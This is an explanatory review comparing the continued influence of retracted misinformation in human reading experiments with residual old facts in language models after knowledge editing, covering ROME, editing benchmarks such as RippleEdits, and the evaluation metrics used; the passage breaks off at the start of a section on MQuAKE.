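# Do corrected falsehoods keep shaping language model reasoning after knowledge editing?

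## What it means for a corrected claim to keep its influence

The continued influence effect is people's tendency to keep using a claim in their reasoning after they have learned that it is false. Psychologists usually study it by giving people a short news story and later correcting part of it. They find the effect even in readers who "demonstrably remember" the correction (*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*). Language models seem to do something similar. After engineers overwrite a fact in a model, it may state the new version when asked for it but still use the old one to answer other questions.

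The best-known of the news stories is about a warehouse fire. Readers are told early on that "cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders" had been in a closet, and some messages later the police report that the closet was empty. When an experimenter then asks what could have caused the explosions, readers often mention the gas cylinders. The quoted wording comes from Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, whose participants read the story in French translation.

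Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, describe an edit that makes Biden the US president in place of Obama. After the edit, the model answers Biden when asked who holds the office, but when asked who the president's wife is, it may answer Michelle Obama instead of Jill Biden.

### Changing one fact in a trained model

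Knowledge editing means changing a trained model's output about a chosen fact without retraining the model from the start. Researchers write the fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for instance (USA, president, Obama), and the edit replaces the object. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, writes the edit as e = (s, r, o → o∗), where o is the old object and o∗ is the new one. The "old fact" is what the model held before the edit and the "new fact" is what the edit is supposed to install, regardless of which is true.

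An edit differs from the correction in the fire story because it always supplies a new answer, o∗, to replace the old one. The police message about the closet only retracts the cause, so the reader has no explanation for the fire. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why retractions without a replacement are hard to test in a model. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, they might live in any of several other places, and there would be no way to say which one the model ought to name.

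Researchers can make the swap in several ways. Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit identify the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) that seem to hold the fact and change them directly. A learned editor is a second network that researchers train to produce the weight change. One of these, MEND, transforms the adjustment that ordinary training would make into a more targeted one. Learned editors are fast once trained. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that MEND took about half a second to make ten edits to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, after more than seven hours spent training the editor.

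External memory methods leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC, for example, stores the edits, uses a classifier to decide whether a question falls under one of them, and sends the questions that do to a separate model. Retrieval systems instead fetch the relevant text and put it before the question. Prompting is similar but simpler. The IKE method, for instance, puts the new fact in the prompt with some worked demonstrations. Finetuning trains the model further on the new fact, sometimes updating only one layer. Its most thorough form, synthetic document finetuning, uses many generated documents written as if the new fact were true.

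Memory and prompting methods clearly leave the old fact in the weights, so the new fact has to override it each time the model answers. It is much less clear what happens to the old fact when a method changes the weights, and ROME shows why.

### The ROME update

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first investigated where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They gave it prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled the subject's name with random noise, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the network's internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most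 of that effect came through the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately.

So they treated the weight matrix in one of these layers as a lookup table. A vector that stands for the subject goes in (the key), and a vector that carries what the model has stored about the subject comes out (the value). An edit writes one new pair into the table:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

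W is the original matrix and Ŵ the edited one. The key k∗ is the layer's internal activity at the end of the subject's name, averaged over 50 random lead-in texts so that it does not depend on any one context. The value v∗ is a vector that makes the model produce the new object o∗ when it replaces the layer's normal output. Meng and colleagues find v∗ by optimization, with a penalty for changing the model's general description of the subject. Wk∗ is the layer's original output for this subject, so v∗ − Wk∗ is the new output minus the old.

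C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and it records which directions are common among keys. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from those directions to disturb other subjects as little as possible. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the name. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that Ŵk∗ equals v∗.

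The edit therefore removes the old value for this key at this layer. But the formula changes only one matrix, so any trace of the old fact in other layers remains, as does any route to the fact that does not pass through k∗. The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The procedure does not determine what else would have to change if the new fact were true.

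### The four usual scores

According to *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), researchers originally judged editing methods on reliability, generalization and locality. Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the edited question. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives the example "Who is the president of Mexico?", where the edit scores 1 if the model answers Claudia Sheinbaum. Generalization is the same share, measured on rephrased versions of the question.

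Locality is the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers as it did before the edit. An edit can change some of these answers too. When Meng and colleagues used MEND to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model also gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist.

Yao and colleagues added portability, the share of correct answers to questions that depend on the edited fact without asking for it directly. They edited a model's answer for which university Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, then asked which city he lived in as a student. The answer should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. They kept only questions where the model already knew the second link (here, where the University of Michigan is), so a failure could not be due to not knowing that link. Their portability test also covers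 other names for the same subject and questions that reverse the relation.

Portability is usually far lower than reliability. In tests by Yao and colleagues, ROME scored 99.18% for reliability on GPT-J and 50.91% on questions like the one about Humphrey. *EtCon* (2025) reports portability of 26.2% and 24.3% for its method on two newer models, higher than the competing methods. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran long sequences of edits on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and AlphaEdit scored 69.49 for reliability and 8.58 for portability.

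These gaps don't show that old facts are still influencing the model, because portability counts right answers and doesn't distinguish between kinds of wrong answer. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the edit concerns the country where jazz began. The portability question asks in which country the genre played by the musician Hamid Drake was created, and the locality question asks what genre he plays. A model that can no longer recall what Drake plays will get the portability question wrong, whatever it now holds about jazz. Editing can also do much more damage than that. After a run of ROME edits to a reasoning model, Ren and colleagues measured a reliability of 1 and zeros for the other three scores, which reflected a model that had stopped working rather than one that had kept its old facts.

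### Residual influence

What a study of continued influence needs is the rate at which answers match the old claim, and something to compare that rate with:

residual influence = claim-consistent rate after correction − never-exposed baseline

The never-exposed baseline is how often people or models that never saw the claim give the same answers. For example, suppose 60% of readers blame the chemicals when nobody corrects the story, 35% blame them after a correction, and 10% of readers who never heard of any chemicals blame them anyway. The claim originally added 50 percentage points (60 − 10), and 25 remain after the correction (35 − 10), so half of the original effect has survived.

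The size of the residue depends heavily on the baseline. If 30% of unexposed readers would have guessed chemicals, the same 60 and 35 leave a residue of only 5 points out of an original 30. People might guess chemicals unprompted when they read about a warehouse fire. Laurent and colleagues make this point against an earlier replication, in which readers who had seen the claim and readers in the control group mentioned it equally often. The replication team still saw continued influence. They argued that their control group had read a correction that named the paint and the gas cylinders, which could have planted the idea. If they were right, their control group was not unexposed, and the experiment had no usable baseline.

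A simple design can include all the necessary groups. In *Did he or didn't he?*, participants read a series of statements about a man called John. One group read that John had an affair with his best friend's wife and later read a retraction, another read the accusation with no retraction, and a third read a neutral statement instead. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) reviews work in which corrections reduce reliance on a claim, but often not to the level of people who never saw it. However, the first of the paper's own two experiments compares only corrected and uncorrected readers, so it can show that corrections helped but not how much influence was left.

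For models, the closest thing to an unexposed reader is a matching model trained without the falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, train one model on false statements about capital cities and another on the same documents in the same order, but with the true capitals. They also train a second model on the true version from a different random seed, to measure how much two models trained on true statements differ by chance.

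It is harder to find a comparison model that never learned the old fact when studying edited models. The fact came in with the original training, so the comparison model would have to be trained from scratch. Hase and colleagues train a small model from scratch on an artificial corpus, which gives them full control over what it has seen, but this is not an option for a large commercial model. When an editing study has no such comparison, its original-answer rate (the share of downstream answers that match the old fact) is best read as an upper limit on residual influence.

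### Three conditions

A study shows that a corrected claim still has influence if the correction registered and the old claim itself reappears more often than at baseline.

Before concluding that a corrected claim still has influence, researchers need to check that the correction registered. With people, they can ask directly, as Connor Desai and Reimers did with two questions about whether anything in the report had been corrected. With models, they can ask directly about the edited fact, and some edited models fail this test. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) found reliability close to zero for ROME, MEMIT and MEND after many edits in sequence. If such a model gives the old answer downstream, the failed edit is enough to explain it.

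An edited model can also pass a test while the old claim still influences it. In CounterFact, the test set that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, an edit succeeds on the main score if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, but the old one may still be quite probable. Ren and colleagues describe reasoning models that produce the right next word after an edit and then drift back to outdated knowledge as they reason.

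A corrected claim keeps its influence only if the old content reappears, so researchers have to count old answers separately from other errors. Tian and Rizoiu do this by scoring each choice as the true capital, the false one from training, or some other city. The test questions must also have different answers under the old and new facts. The survey of knowledge editing illustrates portability with the question of which party the US president belongs to. After an edit from Obama to Biden, that question can't show whether the old fact still has influence, since both are Democrats.

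If a model gives the old answer 35% of the time after a correction, the old claim may still have a large influence or none, depending on the baseline rate.

### True facts overwritten with false ones

Most of the evidence on edited models also differs from the fire story in the direction of the change. A real correction replaces a false claim with a true one, but almost all tests of editing methods do the reverse, as Hase and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Each of CounterFact's 21,919 records is built around a false statement that the edit is meant to install in place of a true one. An edited model that reverts to the old fact in such a test is returning to a truth that agrees with the rest of what it learned in training, rather than to a falsehood like the gas cylinders in the fire story.

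It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Related facts support a true fact, which should make it harder to dislodge than an isolated error. But Hase and colleagues cite an earlier finding that putting falsehoods into a model is easier than correcting its mistakes (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*). If so, the usual tests overstate how well editing methods correct mistakes.

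The 2024 paper proposes two ways to test edits that replace a false claim with a true one. Researchers can edit in facts that became true only after the model's training data ends, such as the election of a new president, though success there may not carry over to old, entrenched misunderstandings. They can also train an error into the model and then correct it. This second method is closest to what happens to the reader of the fire story, but the results may depend on how the error was trained in.

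## Experiments on people who read a claim and then its retraction

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced the warehouse fire story in 1988 to test whether readers can edit their memory of an event after learning that part of what they read was wrong. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, at the University of Michigan, adapted the story, and many later experiments follow the design in their 1994 journal article. They had already described the procedure and some early results in two conference papers.

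### The fire story step by step

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 undergraduates a booklet of 13 short messages about the fire, one to a page. The students read at their own pace and could not turn back. Two of the three groups read in message 5 that the closet contained paint and gas cylinders. One of these groups read the retraction on the next page, and the other read it in message 12. The third group never saw the claim and instead read in message 5 that the closet was empty.

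After reading, the students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. The questionnaire began with ten fact questions about what the messages had stated. Ten inference questions followed, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" and "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" The answers to these were not in the messages, so students had to work them out from their understanding of the fire. The fact questions came first so that the inference questions could not bias the answers to them. Two final questions checked whether the student had noticed a correction or contradiction.

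A coder who did not know which group a student belonged to then sorted the answers. The averages per student were:

| | Retraction at once | Retraction later | Never read the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit carelessly stored paint and gas | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Answers that fit other details, such as the stored stationery | 2.9 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Direct mentions of the paint or cylinders | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

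Nearly everyone remembered the retraction (90.9% of the group that read it at once and all of the group that read it later), and excluding the few who didn't did not change the pattern. The three groups also remembered the rest of the story equally well. The residual influence was 2.2 to 2.7 answers per student, relative to the students who never read the claim.

Johnson and Seifert varied the timing of the retraction to find out when the claim starts to influence readers' reasoning. Students who read the retraction on the next page showed at least as much influence as those who read it later, even though they had almost no time to draw conclusions from the claim. This counts against the idea that the influence might come from conclusions readers draw before the retraction and then fail to trace and undo. The explosions and toxic fumes also came up only after these students had read the retraction,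 so they must have used the paint and cylinders to explain them when they already knew that the closet was empty.

This experiment had no group that read the claim without a retraction, so it could not show how much the retraction helped. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, included such a group. Students who read only the claim gave an average of 3.88 answers that fit it, and students who also read the retraction gave 3.40. A comparison group, which read about paint and gas cylinders only as goods on sale in a shop across the street, gave 1.13. The claim therefore added 2.75 answers, and the retraction removed only 0.48 of them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

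However, only 13.1% of the students across all three groups named the paint and cylinders when asked what was responsible for the fire, while 64.5% mentioned them at least once without adding that the report was false. Many students who did not name them as the cause still used them to explain the smoke or the explosions.

### The replication from Lille

Psychologists often express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). The first experiment in the 1994 article had a d of 1.52, which is very large. Laurent and colleagues found a d of 0.69 in their French replication.

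The 44 participants read the story online and answered six inference questions. For each question, they divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which fit the retracted claim. Those who had read the claim and its retraction gave the answers that fit the claim an average of 21.7 points out of 60, compared with 15.8 for those who had never read the claim. Both groups remembered the story about equally well.

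The replication is stronger evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.29, from almost nothing to nearly the original figure. The format also produced a high baseline in the control group, which never saw the claim. Dividing the points evenly would give the matching answers 15 out of 60, so this group was close to indifferent between the options. Laurent and colleagues list the closed questions, the online setting and the French-speaking sample as possible reasons for the smaller effect. They also cite an earlier comparison in which Chinese readers showed more continued influence than Australian readers.

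### Pooled estimates

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give different estimates of how much a claim persists, on average, after correction. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated the effect at d = 0.75 to 1.06. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only –.05, which corresponds to a d of about 0.1 and was barely statistically significant (p = .045).

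One estimate is roughly ten times the other, and the fire story experiments, including the one from Lille, are much closer to the higher figure. An average near zero can still include studies with a large effect, and Walter and Tukachinsky found that the success of a correction depended on its coherence, its source and its fit with what the audience already believed. A typical value for continued influence therefore doesn't predict any particular case well.

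A correction can also greatly reduce a falsehood's influence without removing it. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found a moderate correlation of .35 between corrections and changes in belief. The correlation was .48 for falsehoods that experimenters had made up and .14 for falsehoods already in circulation. Experiments with invented stories like the warehouse fire may therefore overstate how well corrections work against beliefs people already hold.

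Researchers still disagree about whether corrections of false scientific claims work on average. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin found no reliable benefit. Butler and colleagues criticized it in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), and Chan and Albarracin responded in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). The meta-analysis combined studies of belief updating, belief perseverance, debunking, correction and continued influence. These tasks are so different that their average is hard to interpret as the share of a claim's influence that survives its retraction.

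### How the form of the question changes the result

Open questions let readers bring up the claim unprompted, but coders then have to decide what counts as a mention. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, the coders did not count one reader's answer that the fire spread because the shop held many flammable things, since it named neither the paint nor the gas. Closed questions avoid such decisions, but they list the gas cylinders as a possible answer, which may remind readers of a claim they would not otherwise have thought of.

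The same paper compared open and closed questions in two pairs of online experiments. In the first pair, with 78 and 75 participants, a plain retraction clearly reduced mentions of the claim when the questions were open, but not reliably when they were closed. In the second pair, with about twice as many people, the retraction helped with closed questions but made no detectable difference with open ones. If the question format were responsible, both pairs should have had the same result. Chance variation in modest samples is a more likely explanation, and the authors think small samples may also explain much of the disagreement in the older literature.

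Some of what looks like continued influence in these experiments may come from readers who noticed the retraction but never absorbed its content. One fact question tested whether readers knew what the closet had contained before the fire. Only 23% of those given a plain retraction and 25% of those also given another explanation for the fire chose the correct answer, that the closet was empty. With four answers to choose from, guessing would give 25%. Most participants across the paper's experiments could recall that a correction had occurred, but remembering that the police sent a second message is easier than knowing what was in the closet.

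Both formats also push people to name a cause. Participants who answered open questions online had to type at least 25 characters, and those who answered closed questions had to assign all ten points. A reader who accepts the retraction and has no other explanation for the explosions can't easily say so. Newman and Mayo (2025), in the conference poster *Let Me Tell You That I Don't Know*, suggest that this pressure may be one reason the effect turns up so widely. They found that an "I don't know" option gives a more accurate picture of whether people recognize that they lack the relevant knowledge. We don't yet know how much of the effect would disappear with such an option. The question matters most for plain retractions, after which "I don't know" is often the best answer.

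### Where the effect is weak or absent

Continued influence is much less consistent when the claim is about a person. *Did he or didn't he?* had people read 27 statements about John and later rate how likable he was. The retraction of an accusation against him was hard to miss, since it began with the word "RETRACTION" and had "NOT" in capitals. The accusation still affected readers' impressions in one of the three experiments, but they discounted it completely in the other two. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found no continued influence in four experiments, but it asked for a new rating after every statement, which may have drawn attention to the most recent one. The 2025 experiments asked only at the end, and this produced the effect only once.

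The paper also reviews cases in which a retracted claim kept affecting how readers judged a person. Readers thought less of a fictional politician after a corrected allegation about donations from a convicted felon, but only if the politician belonged to the party they opposed. In another study, a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to count against the patient after it was retracted. These claims fit what readers may already have believed about the other party or about mental illness. In contrast, retracting a claim that an ordinary student had slapped his girlfriend removed its influence completely.

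Fitting the story does not seem to be enough for a retracted claim to keep influencing readers. Each of the three 2025 experiments added a statement that fit the accusation, such as that John and his wife had met with a marriage therapist, and two still found no lasting influence. A false report about John may be easier to drop because little else in the story depends on it, whereas a reader of the fire story who drops the gas cylinders still has to explain the explosions.

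Some researchers have worried that a correction could even strengthen belief in a false claim by repeating it and making it more familiar. This backfire effect appears to be rare. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick call it "elusive" in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* and note that earlier research had found little sign of it. In one earlier study, corrections that explicitly repeated the false claim worked better than those that avoided it.

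A correction might also introduce a false claim to people who hadn't heard it. The disputed control group in the earlier replication, reported in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, learned of the claim only through its correction and still mentioned the paint and cylinders. The experiments can't show whether the correction gave them the idea, because every group read something about the paint or cylinders.

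### Why readers keep using a retracted claim

One explanation is that readers build a mental model of what caused what in the event and don't fully update it after the retraction. The gas cylinders explain the explosions, so removing them from the model leaves a gap. Readers may be more comfortable with a complete but false account than with a true one that is incomplete.

The comparison group in Johnson and Seifert's 1993 experiment supports the view that a claim must help explain events in the story to shape later answers, and that remembering it isn't enough. Of the students who read about a shop across the street that sold paint and gas cylinders, 80% remembered what it sold, but they hardly used this information to explain anything.

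In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the explanation more directly by measuring readers' understanding while they read. Their 435 participants read a news report about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in the river. A named reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and another reporter later said there was no evidence against the company. Each reporter was either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger with a record of misleading people.

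All participants answered nine questions about the situation right after the claim and the same nine right after the retraction, for instance about the health risk from the water or the likely legal consequences. Half of the participants learned about each reporter's record before reading the reporter's statement, and the other half learned about it only after these questions. Everyone then did other tasks for 45 minutes before rating six statements that fit the original accusation.

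If a source's credibility matters because it shapes the mental model readers build, learning about it after they have built the model should make no difference. If it matters because it affects what people bring to mind when they make judgments, learning about it late should still have an effect, since everyone learned about it long before the final ratings.

Participants who learned the reporters' records late did not change their agreement with the accusation in response. Among the half of the sample who knew the records from the start, a credible accuser increased final agreement and a credible retractor reduced it, with effects of about equal strength. Across the whole sample, participants' understanding of the event right after the retraction also predicted their final agreement well, with a correlation of .57. In a statistical model linking credibility, understanding and final agreement,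 the accuser's credibility affected agreement only through understanding, while the retractor's credibility also affected it in some other way.

This is strong evidence that much of the effect arises while people read, but weaker evidence about mental models. The nine questions and the six final statements both measure how far someone accepts the accusation, so they would correlate even if readers had no connected model of the event. Participants may also have forgotten the late descriptions during the 45 minutes. The credibility ratings at the end can't rule this out, because participants could see the descriptions again when they gave them. The main experiment also had no group that never read the accusation, so it shows what raises or lowers agreement after a retraction but not how much of that agreement is residual influence.

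A second explanation is that readers store both the claim and the retraction, but when they answer, the claim comes to mind automatically while the retraction takes effort to recall. Consistent with this, retracted claims keep more influence when they are more familiar or when people recollect the retraction less well. The explanation also fits the readers who saw only a correction and still mentioned the gas cylinders, since they never had a chance to build a model around the claim.

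The usual memory check can't distinguish between the two explanations. Almost all of Johnson and Seifert's students could report the retraction when asked, but they may not have thought of it while explaining the explosions. Late information about the reporters is a better test, and the results counted against an explanation based on retrieval alone. Hey and colleagues don't regard the two explanations as mutually exclusive, and they report some results that incomplete updating alone can't explain.

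Readers may also remember the retraction but not believe it. O'Rear and Radvansky argued in *Failure to accept retractions* (2020) that this accounts for part of the effect. It may then be reasonable for these readers to keep relying on the claim. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that such a closet holds gas cylinders, and a source that is right nine times out of ten reports that it did. The chance rises to about 69%. If an equally reliable source then denies it, the two reports cancel out and the chance falls back to 20%. But if the denial comes from a source that is right only six times out of ten, the chance is still 60%.

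In the fire story, the claim and the retraction come from the same police investigator, so the retraction should count for at least as much as the claim. However, the messages in between describe thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, which are odd for a stationery warehouse but would be expected from burning paint and gas cylinders. People in the control group, who never read about gas cylinders, rarely thought of them from these details. The details could still give someone who has read the claim a good reason to doubt that the closet was empty.

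Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccination against misinformation*, measured belief in the claim and belief in the retraction separately. Earlier studies had found that people tend to believe the claim more than its correction, whoever delivers the correction. In the new experiment, belief in the claim predicted how much people relied on it, but belief in the retraction did not. So persuading readers that a retraction is sound may not be enough if they still find the original claim plausible.

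Disbelief in the retraction also fits the results of Hey and colleagues, since it makes sense to give less weight to a blogger who has misled people before. Their study separates effects during reading from effects during recall, but it does not distinguish readers who fail to update from those who decide not to. To do that, an experiment would have to ask participants whether they accept the retraction as well as whether they remember it.

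### What makes a correction work better

Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, note that decades of research have identified several ways to reduce the effect, but few ways to eliminate it. The best-known way is to replace the claim with another explanation. In their second 1993 experiment, Johnson and Seifert followed the retraction with a report that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums, which pointed to arson. The 81 students gave these average numbers of answers:

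| | Claim only | Claim and retraction | Claim, retraction and arson evidence | Arson evidence, never read the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit the paint and gas | 4.32 | 4.14 | 2.60 | 2.10 |
| Answers that fit arson | 1.47 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Direct mentions of the paint or cylinders | 3.47 | 3.71 | 3.25 | 0.29 |

The retraction alone barely reduced the claim's effect on students' answers. When the retraction came with evidence of arson as a replacement explanation, the average number of answers that fit the claim fell to within half an answer of the average for the group that had never read it. The replacement therefore removed about three quarters of the claim's original effect. Only 75% of the students who received the replacement remembered the retraction, compared with 95% of those who received the retraction alone. These results are easier to explain if the replacement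 filled a gap in the students' account of the fire than if it helped them recall the correction.

However, direct mentions of the paint and gas cylinders hardly changed. Some of them may be harmless, because the count includes the free summaries, in which students retold the story. The replacement gave students another cause to use when they had to explain something, but it clearly didn't make them forget the paint and gas cylinders.

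Later results for replacement are weaker. In the first pair of experiments in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, a retraction with the arson explanation clearly reduced mentions of the claim compared with no correction. Whether it did better than a plain retraction depended on the analysis. With closed questions, the data were about four times as likely if there was a real difference than if there was none, but a conventional significance test found no significant difference. With open questions, the data slightly favored no difference. Buczel and colleagues also cite studies in which an alternative did not help, and note that outside the laboratory there is often no credible alternative to offer.

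*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) tested a specific warning that explained the continued influence effect to people before they read the story, and found that it reduced but did not eliminate their reliance on the outdated information. According to Buczel and colleagues, a warning combined with an alternative explanation works better than either alone. Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis suggests that warnings are less effective than rebuttals, with a correlation of .16 for forewarnings and .38 for rebuttals. Appeals to coherence had the highest correlation, at .55.

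Inoculation is a more elaborate kind of warning. People learn that someone may try to mislead them and see examples of misleading arguments with refutations, to help them resist later attempts. Buczel and colleagues inoculated half of their participants before all of them read stories with retractions from sources that were expert, trustworthy or both. Inoculated readers relied less on the retracted claim if the source of the retraction was both expert and trustworthy. The source made no difference among the other readers. Inoculation therefore seems to make people pay attention to who is making a correction, in which case it would do little for a correction from a doubtful source.

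Other experiments found that the source of a retraction matters even without such training. Earlier work reviewed by Buczel and colleagues found that a retraction helped if its source was trustworthy, and that the source's expertise made no difference. Hey and colleagues found a clear benefit when the retraction came from a credible source, but their unreliable source was a blogger who lacked both expertise and honesty, so the contrast was stronger. In the meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky, corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well if that source had been credible or if people had encountered the claim several times before the correction.

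Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections were less effective after a delay. Johnson and Seifert's first experiment found no such disadvantage, but its longest delay was only a few pages of a booklet. Repeating the retraction has helped only in some conditions. In one study reviewed by Buczel and colleagues, several retractions worked better than one if readers had met the claim several times, but the extra retractions added nothing if they had met it once.

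In *The Implications of Corrections*, Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994) found that two corrections explaining how the mistake came about differed only marginally in effectiveness from corrections without an explanation. One explained that an expected delivery of paint and gas cylinders had not arrived, and the other that the closet had contained coffee and soda cans. It seems natural that such explanations would make a correction more convincing, since readers may otherwise wonder why anyone mentioned gas cylinders.

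Connor Desai and Reimers made the explanation more explicit. They presented the fire story to 365 people as a series of tweets, with either no correction, a plain correction, one that attributed the claim to an honest error or one that attributed it to a deliberate lie. They also rewrote the surrounding details to point less clearly to paint and gas. All three corrections reduced mentions of the claim, and they found no evidence that either explanation reduced them further than the plain correction did. A second experiment gave the same result. It also included a van crash story with the same structure as the fire story, in which the continued influence effect was much weaker.

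## Question tests for edited models

Researchers test edited models much as Johnson and Seifert tested readers of the fire story, by asking questions whose answers depend on the corrected fact. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, may contain tens of thousands of questions, so having a coder judge every answer isn't practical. Its builders need to know the right answers in advance, and they usually derive them from a database of facts.

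### How RippleEdits derives its questions

If Lionel Messi's team changes from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and his country of residence should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such consequences the ripple effects of an edit and introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether edited models get them right. Its facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples.

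RippleEdits has 2,000 edits that install recent facts, added or changed in Wikidata in the 250 days after July 2022. These are true updates for a model whose training data ends earlier. Another 1,000 edits change randomly chosen facts, and 1,000 change facts about subjects with very popular Wikipedia pages. The random and popular edits are false, because a program replaces the object of each fact with another of the same type. For example, it might change the capital of France from Paris to London.

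Cohen and colleagues hand-wrote logical rules for 54 relations to work out what else should change after an edit. If a person's mother changes, for example, the new mother's other children become that person's siblings. A program applies the rules to Wikidata to find the new answers and phrases each question with a template. Each edit has about 19 to 27 questions on average, depending on the kind of fact. In a check of 200 random questions, all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

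The questions stay within two steps of the edited fact, because some edits have almost endless consequences. Moving Rome from Italy to France, for example, would also change the Colosseum's country, the language people speak in Rome and much else.

### One edit and six kinds of question

Cohen and colleagues illustrate their six criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

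| Criterion | Example question | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, since the relation holds in both directions |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession is now a right answer |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, since Prince founded the label |
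| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, since this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The two compositionality criteria use multi-hop questions. The first requires the model to go from the edited fact to a fact about Carminowe. The second requires it to identify that the question is about Prince before it can use the edited fact.

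It isn't always clear what an edit should change. In this example Prince's mother stays the same, but one of the rules that Cohen and colleagues describe gives a person the same mother as their sibling, so Prince would get Carminowe's mother instead. If the brothers share a mother, one man's mother has to change, and the edit doesn't specify whose.

The Prince edit also can't show whether an old fact still has influence, because it only adds a sibling, and Tyka Nelson remains a right answer to most of these questions. A test of continued influence needs an edit that replaces a fact, such as one that makes London the capital of France. After that edit, the correct answer to "Which river runs through the French capital?" should be the Thames, and "the Seine" would match the old fact. Even then, only the first four criteria can reveal the old fact's influence. Preservation and relation specificity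 measure damage to other facts, so the correct answers to their questions are the same as before the edit.

### The first RippleEdits scores

Cohen and colleagues scored an edit only if the model gave the new answer to the direct question afterwards. They also dropped questions that depended on facts the model got wrong before the edit. These two checks rule out most errors that come from a failed edit or missing knowledge, but the second also removed many questions. For the random facts, it left only about a third of the questions for GPT-2 XL.

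In 2023 tests, three editing methods (ROME, MEMIT and MEND) had average scores between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the kind of fact. They scored at least 86.8% when questions used another name for the subject, but much lower on the other criteria. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on both kinds of multi-hop question. MEND did better on logical generalization (39.1%) but much worse on multi-hop questions (17.0% and 13.6%).

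Popular subjects were the hardest to edit consistently. ROME's score for logical generalization on GPT-J was 53.8% for random facts but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because a popular subject has more related facts that would need to change.

The simplest method, which also performed best, left the model unchanged and stated the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On LLaMA, a model with seven billion parameters, it scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. On the much larger GPT-3, it scored between 77.7% and 90.3%. However, the word "imagine" presents the new fact as a supposition, and a model can reason well from it without having accepted the correction.

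### MQuAKE and MeLLo

Zhong and colleagues published MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions, in the same year. Each question chains two to four facts. One part, MQuAKE-CF, uses edits that insert false facts, and another, MQuAKE-T, uses facts that changed over time.

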